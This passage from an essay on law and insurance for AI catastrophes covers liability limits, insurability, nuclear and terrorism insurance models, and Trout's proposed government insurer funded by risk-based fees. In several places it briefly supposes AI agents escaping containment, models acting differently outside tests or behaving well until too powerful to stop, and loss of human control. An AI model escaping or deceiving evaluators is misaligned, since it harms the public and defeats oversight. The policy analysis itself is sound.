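| Most it can lose | $20 trillion | $1 trillion |
| Expected loss without the safeguard | $20 billion | $1 billion |
| Saving from the safeguard | $10 billion | $0.5 billion |
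| Saving minus the $5 billion cost | $5 billion gain | $4.5 billion loss |

The safeguard is worth far more to society than it costs, but a developer that cared only about profit wouldn't buy it. Such a developer might also train models that it shouldn't train at all. If the model in this example would earn $3 billion, the developer would expect to gain $2 billion after liability, even though the expected harm is $20 billion.

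A loss of $20 trillion is conceivable. In 2020 the economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers estimated that Covid-19 would cost the United States alone about $16 trillion, counting deaths and illness as well as lost output.

Shavell found that the problem is less severe under negligence than under strict liability. Suppose the safeguard cost $800 million instead. Under strict liability it would save the developer $500 million, because half the risk would remain. Under negligence it could save the whole $1 billion, because a developer that had taken proper care would owe nothing after an accident. The developer would therefore buy the safeguard under negligence but not under strict liability. Negligence has this effect only if a court would know that careful developers use the safeguard. If the safeguard cost $5 billion, the developer would refuse it under either rule.

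A judgment-proof company also has little reason to buy insurance. A fair premium for the full $20 trillion would be $20 billion, and $19 billion of that would cover harm the developer could not pay for anyway.

### How much could a developer pay?

Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* (Oreskovic, 2026). OpenAI was reportedly worth $1.25 trillion that month, according to *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher, 2026).

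These figures are a fair guide to what the owners could lose, but they greatly overstate what victims could collect. A share price reflects the profits investors expect, and after a catastrophe they might expect none. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reports that Anthropic had $131 billion on hand before the sale. Anthropic (2026) announced that it sold about 956 million new shares at $83 each, or roughly $79 billion before fees, which brings the total to about $210 billion. But Mowshowitz also puts its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, so victims might have to compete with suppliers for the money.

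A bankrupt developer's models might be among its most valuable remaining assets. Creditors would want to sell them to the highest bidder, as Character.AI planned to do with its platform and its users' chats. In the worst case, victims' best chance of compensation would be the proceeds from selling the model that harmed them.

Some owners may also have taken money out by then, as Purdue's owners did. Existing shareholders sold about $2 billion of stock in Anthropic's offering, and victims of a later accident ordinarily couldn't claim any of the proceeds.

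### What makes a risk insurable?

Insurance works well for house fires. Insurers have long records of how often houses burn and what they cost to rebuild. They can check whether a house has smoke alarms, and the damage from any one fire is limited. Fires in different states are also mostly unrelated.

The economist Baruch Berliner set out eight tests of insurability in 1982. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) lists them: whether losses happen at random, the largest possible loss, the average loss, how exposed the insurer is to losses, whether the customer knows more than the insurer, the premium, the limits on cover, and whether the insurance is compatible with public policy.

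Many AI risks could pass these tests. A shop's chatbot that quotes the wrong price will do so at random, fairly often and at modest cost, so an insurer can learn what to charge. A catastrophe fails several of them:

- **No record.** It has never happened, so an insurer has no claims from which to estimate its chance or cost.
- **No clear maximum.** An insurer can limit its own payment, but then most of the harm remains uninsured.
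- **Unequal knowledge.** The developer knows much more about its model than the insurer does, and neither fully understands it.
- **Deliberate harm.** A terrorist chooses when to attack and looks for the weakest safeguards, so past losses are a poor guide to future ones.

Losses that happen together are also harder to insure. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 businesses, each with a 1 percent chance of losing $1 million in a year. If the losses are independent, the insurer can expect about 100 claims and will rarely face more than 130, so $130 million is nearly always enough. But if every business relies on the same AI model, and the only risk is that the model fails for all of them at once, the insurer will usually pay nothing and once in a century owe $10 billion. The average cost is the same in both cases, but the insurer has to keep about 77 times as much money available in the second.

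### How insurers treat AI now

Insurers are increasingly excluding AI from general liability policies, which cover businesses that accidentally hurt people or damage property, and from policies for professional mistakes, according to Lucas (2026) in *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI*. In July, Jergler (2026) had described insurers as preparing to exclude the risk in *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*. Verisk, which writes standard wording for American policies, had made this easier by publishing optional exclusions for generative AI that insurers could use from January 2026.

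Other policies don't mention AI, and *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that this could leave claims in dispute. Such disputes can take years. The drug company Merck claimed about $1.4 billion from its insurers after a Russian cyberattack in 2017, but they argued that a standard exclusion for acts of war applied, and the last of them didn't settle until 2024.

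A few companies sell specialist insurance for AI. The German reinsurer Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018. In 2025 a start-up called Armilla began offering policies through Lloyd's of London that pay when a customer's AI tool performs much worse than expected. When such policies were new, their limits were typically tens of millions of dollars at most. They are much better suited to a bank whose chatbot gives bad advice than to the developer of the underlying model.

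AI developers have very little cover. Insurance Journal (2025) relayed a report in October that OpenAI had insurance of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks, though one source thought the real figure was much lower. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon said insurers lacked "enough capacity" to cover companies that provide models. OpenAI was considering setting aside investors' money, perhaps in a captive, an insurance company that a business owns to cover its own risks. OpenAI had raised about $60 billion from investors by then, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds*.

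A large claim can exceed an AI developer's insurance. Anthropic's policies did not fully cover a $1.5 billion copyright settlement, according to *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026). *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the company told investors even the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity or expertise to cover a severe AI incident. The sums involved support this warning, although companies list every danger they can think of in IPO filings, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits.

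| Source of money | Amount | Share of a $20 trillion loss |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's reported insurance, 2025 | Up to $300 million | 0.0015% |
| Anthropic's cash after its share sale | About $210 billion | 1% |
| Capital of all the world's reinsurers, end of 2024 | About $715 billion | 3.6% |
| Market value of Anthropic | $1.5 trillion | 7.5% |

The third figure is Aon's estimate of reinsurers' capital. Reinsurers insure other insurers against very large losses, so their capital is a rough guide to how much catastrophe cover the world has. That capital must also cover hurricanes, earthquakes and everything else they insure. Swiss Re, one of the largest reinsurers, put insured losses from natural disasters in 2024 at $137 billion.

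*The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026) proposes four policy changes to build a better insurance market, so that insurance can speed up the use of AI. A better market would help the bank with the chatbot, but it could not create trillions of dollars of cover for developers.

### Nuclear power's three layers

Private insurers also refused to cover the whole risk of nuclear power in the 1950s, and electricity companies wouldn't build reactors without cover. Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957 to get the industry started. It now works as follows:

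1. The owner of a large nuclear plant buys $500 million of private liability insurance for each site.
2. If an accident costs more, the owner of every large reactor in the country must contribute up to about $166 million per reactor, in yearly instalments of no more than about $25 million. With about 95 reactors, this raises up to $15.8 billion.
3. Above the combined total of about $16.3 billion, the industry owes nothing more under the Act. Congress has promised to take whatever action it thinks necessary to compensate the public, which could mean charging the industry or taxpayers.

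The law sets aside no federal money for the third layer, so victims would depend on a later vote, although *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) describes the government as paying for it. The paper also gives an older figure of about $13 billion for the second layer.

In return for the limit on their liability, nuclear companies give up some of their legal defences, so victims of a serious accident don't have to prove that the operator was careless. The second layer also gives each company a financial reason to worry about safety at the others' plants, which strengthens the peer pressure that made the industry's own inspectors effective.

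*Underwriting the Agent Economy* argues that the system gave insurers the confidence to enter the market while keeping nuclear companies accountable. It proposes similar layers for AI, with the government demanding security measures or transparency in exchange for its backing. The accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 stayed well within the first layer, costing insurers about $71 million. But Japan's government estimated in 2016 that the Fukushima disaster, including cleanup and dismantling the reactors, would cost about $190 billion, almost 12 times what the American system would provide.

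The Act also leaves a judgment-proof problem. Kierans and colleagues point out that it caps liability at the most insurance available to the industry, so it gives a company no financial reason to prevent damage above the cap. Federal licensing and inspection fill that gap, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission can shut a plant down, as it did at Peach Bottom.

A similar pool for AI would have far fewer contributors. If six developers each promised $20 billion, the pool would total $120 billion, more than seven times the nuclear pool but only 0.6 percent of a $20 trillion loss. European countries also have layered nuclear cover, worth at least €1.5 billion under the Paris Convention, but *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) warns that applying the idea to AI could cause disputes over what counts as an "AI incident". It would therefore be harder to decide when an AI pool should pay. Instruments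 can detect a radiation leak, but if a hacker used a chatbot for two of the twenty steps in an attack on a power grid, insurers and developers could argue for years about whether AI had caused the attack.

### Terrorism insurance

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many insurers stopped covering terrorism, and some construction projects stalled because lenders wanted the buildings insured. In 2002 Congress passed the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act, which requires insurers to offer businesses terrorism cover and commits the government to sharing the cost of a large attack.

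The government pays only after the Treasury Secretary certifies an attack and the industry's losses pass $200 million. Each insurer first pays a deductible equal to 20 percent of its previous year's premiums in the relevant types of insurance. The government then pays 80 percent of the rest. An insurer with $10 billion in such premiums and $12 billion in claims would pay the first $2 billion and a fifth of the remaining $10 billion, for a total of $4 billion, and the government would pay $8 billion. Payments stop when the industry's insured losses for the year reach $100 billion.

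The government charges nothing in advance, but it can later recover some or all of its money through a surcharge on policies. It certified no attacks in the programme's first two decades, so the programme has supported the market at little cost.

Terrorism insurance is a useful model for helping victims after an AI disaster, but a poor one for preventing it. It covers the owners of buildings that terrorists might attack and isn't meant to change what terrorists do. A similar programme for AI could help a hospital replace its computers while leaving the developer's incentives unchanged. The existing terrorism insurance law might apply if terrorists used AI to carry out a violent attack, but probably not if an AI agent escaped from a laboratory without anyone intending it.

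### Would compulsory insurance make developers careful?

Cristian Trout, an independent researcher, argues in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) that the law should make developers clearly liable for AI catastrophes and require them to insure against that liability. He argues that insurers could then do some of a regulator's work. An insurer that might have to pay for an accident has a reason to study the risk, inspect its customers and charge careful ones less. From 1866, when boiler explosions were common, the Hartford Steam Boiler company, for example, sent inspectors to the boilers it insured.

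Compulsory insurance can also make companies less careful. *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance* (Shavell, 2005) finds that it tends to improve care when insurers can see how careful their customers are, but to weaken it when they can't. A company with full insurance and a fixed premium saves nothing by preventing an accident. An inspector can see a cracked boiler but would struggle to tell whether a model will behave differently outside a test. Insurers could still check simpler things, such as whether a developer keeps dangerous experiments off the internet.

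Legislators would also have to choose how much coverage to require. Nobody could sell $20 trillion of coverage, so requiring that much would in effect ban frontier AI. A $1 billion requirement would help hospitals that an escaped agent had shut down, but a developer worth $1 trillion could pay that amount without insurance. The requirement would make the most difference for smaller developers, which might otherwise be unable to pay the damages from even a fairly small accident.

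The prospect of a government rescue further weakens the incentive to insure. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) calls this "charity hazard" and says it arises in frontier AI only if a disaster is large enough to force the government to respond and officials think the industry is too important to let fail. The Trump administration treats leadership in AI as a matter of national security, so developers could reasonably expect help. But the paper notes that rescues have limits. BP relied on the government's emergency services after the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010 but eventually had to pay most of the cost.

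### Trout's government insurer

*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes that the government insure the risks that no private company will, and charge developers in advance. Anyone training a model above a certain size would pay a fee for each training run, based on the expected harm.

In the example above, the fee would be $20 billion. The $5 billion safeguard would cut the fee to $10 billion, so installing it would save the developer a net $5 billion. The fee solves the judgment-proof problem because the developer pays while it still has money, whether or not the disaster happens. Trout accepts that the fee amounts to a tax on risk.

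Nuclear companies also used to pay the government a fee, based on each plant's maximum power output. Trout objects that this gave operators no reason to improve safety once they had chosen a plant's size. An AI fee would have to depend on danger, which nobody can measure directly.

His answer is to survey experts, including those who work for developers, with a method called the Bayesian Truth Serum. Each expert gives her own estimate and predicts how others will answer. The survey pays more for answers that are more common than the experts predicted. If 30 percent of experts put the chance of a disaster at 1 in 1,000, but the average prediction was that only 15 percent would, everyone who gave that answer earns a bonus. People tend to think their own opinion is more common than others expect, so an expert's best chance of a bonus is usually to say what she believes.

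Developers would still have a strong reason to understate the danger, since that would lower their fees. Trout proposes using mostly independent experts, possibly ignoring a developer's answers when setting that developer's fee, and fining companies that collude.

The method rewards experts for giving honest estimates, but they could still all be wrong. If they put the chance at 1 in 1,000, the fee for a single training run would be $20 billion, more than the $16.3 billion in revenue that EconoTimes reports Anthropic earned in the first half of 2026. At 1 in 100,000, the fee would be $200 million. Developers would lobby hard over a fee as large as $20 billion. Trout acknowledges that the method needs more testing.

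He prefers his plan to Weil's punitive damages, partly because a developer can see clearly from a fee which risks to reduce, while after a rare and enormous jury award it might hire better lawyers instead of reducing risk. This seems right, and the fee also avoids the constitutional limits on punitive damages. But the plan requires an act of Congress and an agency that can resist pressure from the companies it charges.

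Trout would spend the fees on AI programmes that benefit the public, including safety research that developers chose together. The government would add more to projects with many contributors. Under the standard formula, it adds up the square roots of the contributions and squares the result to get the project's total funding. If one developer gave $4 million, the government would add nothing. If four gave $1 million each, the project would get $16 million, including $12 million from the government.

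The fund would not have to hold enough to pay for the worst case, and it hardly could, since $20 trillion is almost four years of federal revenue. Victims would depend on the government's ability to borrow after a disaster that might also have wrecked the economy. Trout notes that governments are judgment-proof against existential risks.

### Three sizes of harm

A developer can pay for some AI disasters but not for others, and the worst might leave nobody to pay.

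Anthropic or OpenAI could pay for an accident that shut down a chain of hospitals and did $1 billion of damage. The same accident might bankrupt a developer with $500 million a year in revenue, so the amount of damage that can be paid for depends on which company caused it.

Society would survive an epidemic that cost $20 trillion, but the company responsible could not pay for it. Courts would still be open and victims could sue, but they would get a few cents on the dollar at most. In the middle range, a $1 trillion disaster could wipe out the value of Anthropic's shares, so its owners would have a strong reason to prevent it, but the company's cash would cover only about a fifth of the loss.

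The third kind of harm would be so large that no court or claimant remained. Human extinction is the clearest example, and a permanent loss of human control over AI could have the same legal result. The prospect of paying damages can't deter a developer that knows nobody would be left to collect them.

| | Large but payable | Unpayable but survivable | No court or claimant left |
|---|---|---|---|
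| Company promises | Can prevent it, and the company's own interest supports them | Can prevent it, but keeping them may cost the company more than it saves | Can prevent it, but nobody could punish a broken promise afterwards |
| Liability | Can compensate victims and deter carelessness | Deters only up to what the company can lose | No effect from damages |
| State rules | Can expose bad practices, with small fines | Can give a warning, but officials can't block a model | Same |
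| Federal prevention, if Congress creates it | Can prevent it, though liability may be cheaper | Can act whatever the company is worth | Can act, but must succeed the first time |

A court order is an exception to the limits on liability. If California persuades a judge that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance, the judge can order changes that make all three kinds of harm less likely. The state has to prove the danger first, which will be easier after several smaller accidents than before any.

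Federal powers to stop a model would in theory have the widest reach, but they would work only if officials recognised the danger in time. If officials missed it, those powers would protect the public no better than a promise. A state could also stop a model if it gained similar powers and the model was within its jurisdiction.

Regardless of the law, developers have one reason to avoid the third kind of harm, because their owners and staff would die too. But this incentive may be weaker than it sounds. American regulators typically value preventing one death at around $13 million when they decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. At that rate, a person would accept a 0.1 percent risk of death for about $13,000. Many AI researchers and executives stand to make thousands of times as much if their company succeeds. Most of them surely care about their families and everyone else as well,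 but some also believe that a less careful rival would build the same model if they stopped.

### Do smaller accidents make developers careful about the largest ones?

Supporters of liability can reply that it can reduce the risk of a catastrophe even if developers don't fear a $20 trillion lawsuit. Weak containment that lets an agent escape and damage a hospital could also let it cause a catastrophe. If the threat of ordinary lawsuits makes a developer fix its containment, the risk of catastrophe falls too, even though nobody could pay for the damage from one.

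Some safeguards, such as preventing the theft of model weights, monitoring agents and encouraging staff to report problems, should reduce both large and small risks. Whether a developer will pay for them depends on how much the smaller accidents cost it.

In the example above, the $5 billion safeguard saves the developer $0.5 billion by making the catastrophe less likely, so it must save another $4.5 billion on smaller accidents to be worth buying. If it also halves the chance of those, their expected cost without it must be at least $9 billion, such as a 9 percent chance of a $100 billion accident. The known escapes have cost developers far less than that. A $600 million safeguard would need to save only another $100 million on smaller accidents, so the risk of ordinary lawsuits could easily be enough to justify buying it. The reply therefore works for cheap safeguards but not for expensive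 ones, such as delaying a profitable model for months.

Evidence from other industries on whether liability improves safety is mixed. In American aviation, pilots and airlines report near misses, and investigators look for problems that could cause a crash. In the late 1990s, a joint team from airlines, manufacturers and the government began using such data to choose safety improvements, and the risk of dying on a commercial flight fell by 83 percent over the following decade. But airlines also have to satisfy a federal regulator that can ground their planes, so liability can't explain all of that decline.

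The oil industry's experience was worse. An explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 workers in 2005. An investigation led by former Secretary of State James Baker found that BP had wrongly taken its low rate of personal injuries as a sign that its refineries were safe. On 20 April 2010, managers from BP and the rig's owner visited the Deepwater Horizon, partly to congratulate the crew on seven years without an injury that made anyone miss a day's work. The rig exploded that evening, killing 11 people. Habits that prevent falls and crushed fingers did not prevent the blowout, which had different causes.

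AI developers could make the same mistake. Lawsuits over chatbots that encourage suicide might lead a company to hire more people to review conversations, which would do little to keep an agent from escaping. Trout doubts that smaller harms closely linked to uninsurable ones will be easy to find. Near misses are the best candidates, but they seldom lead to damages. If a model behaved well until it was too powerful to stop, only tests for that danger could give its developer a reason to act.
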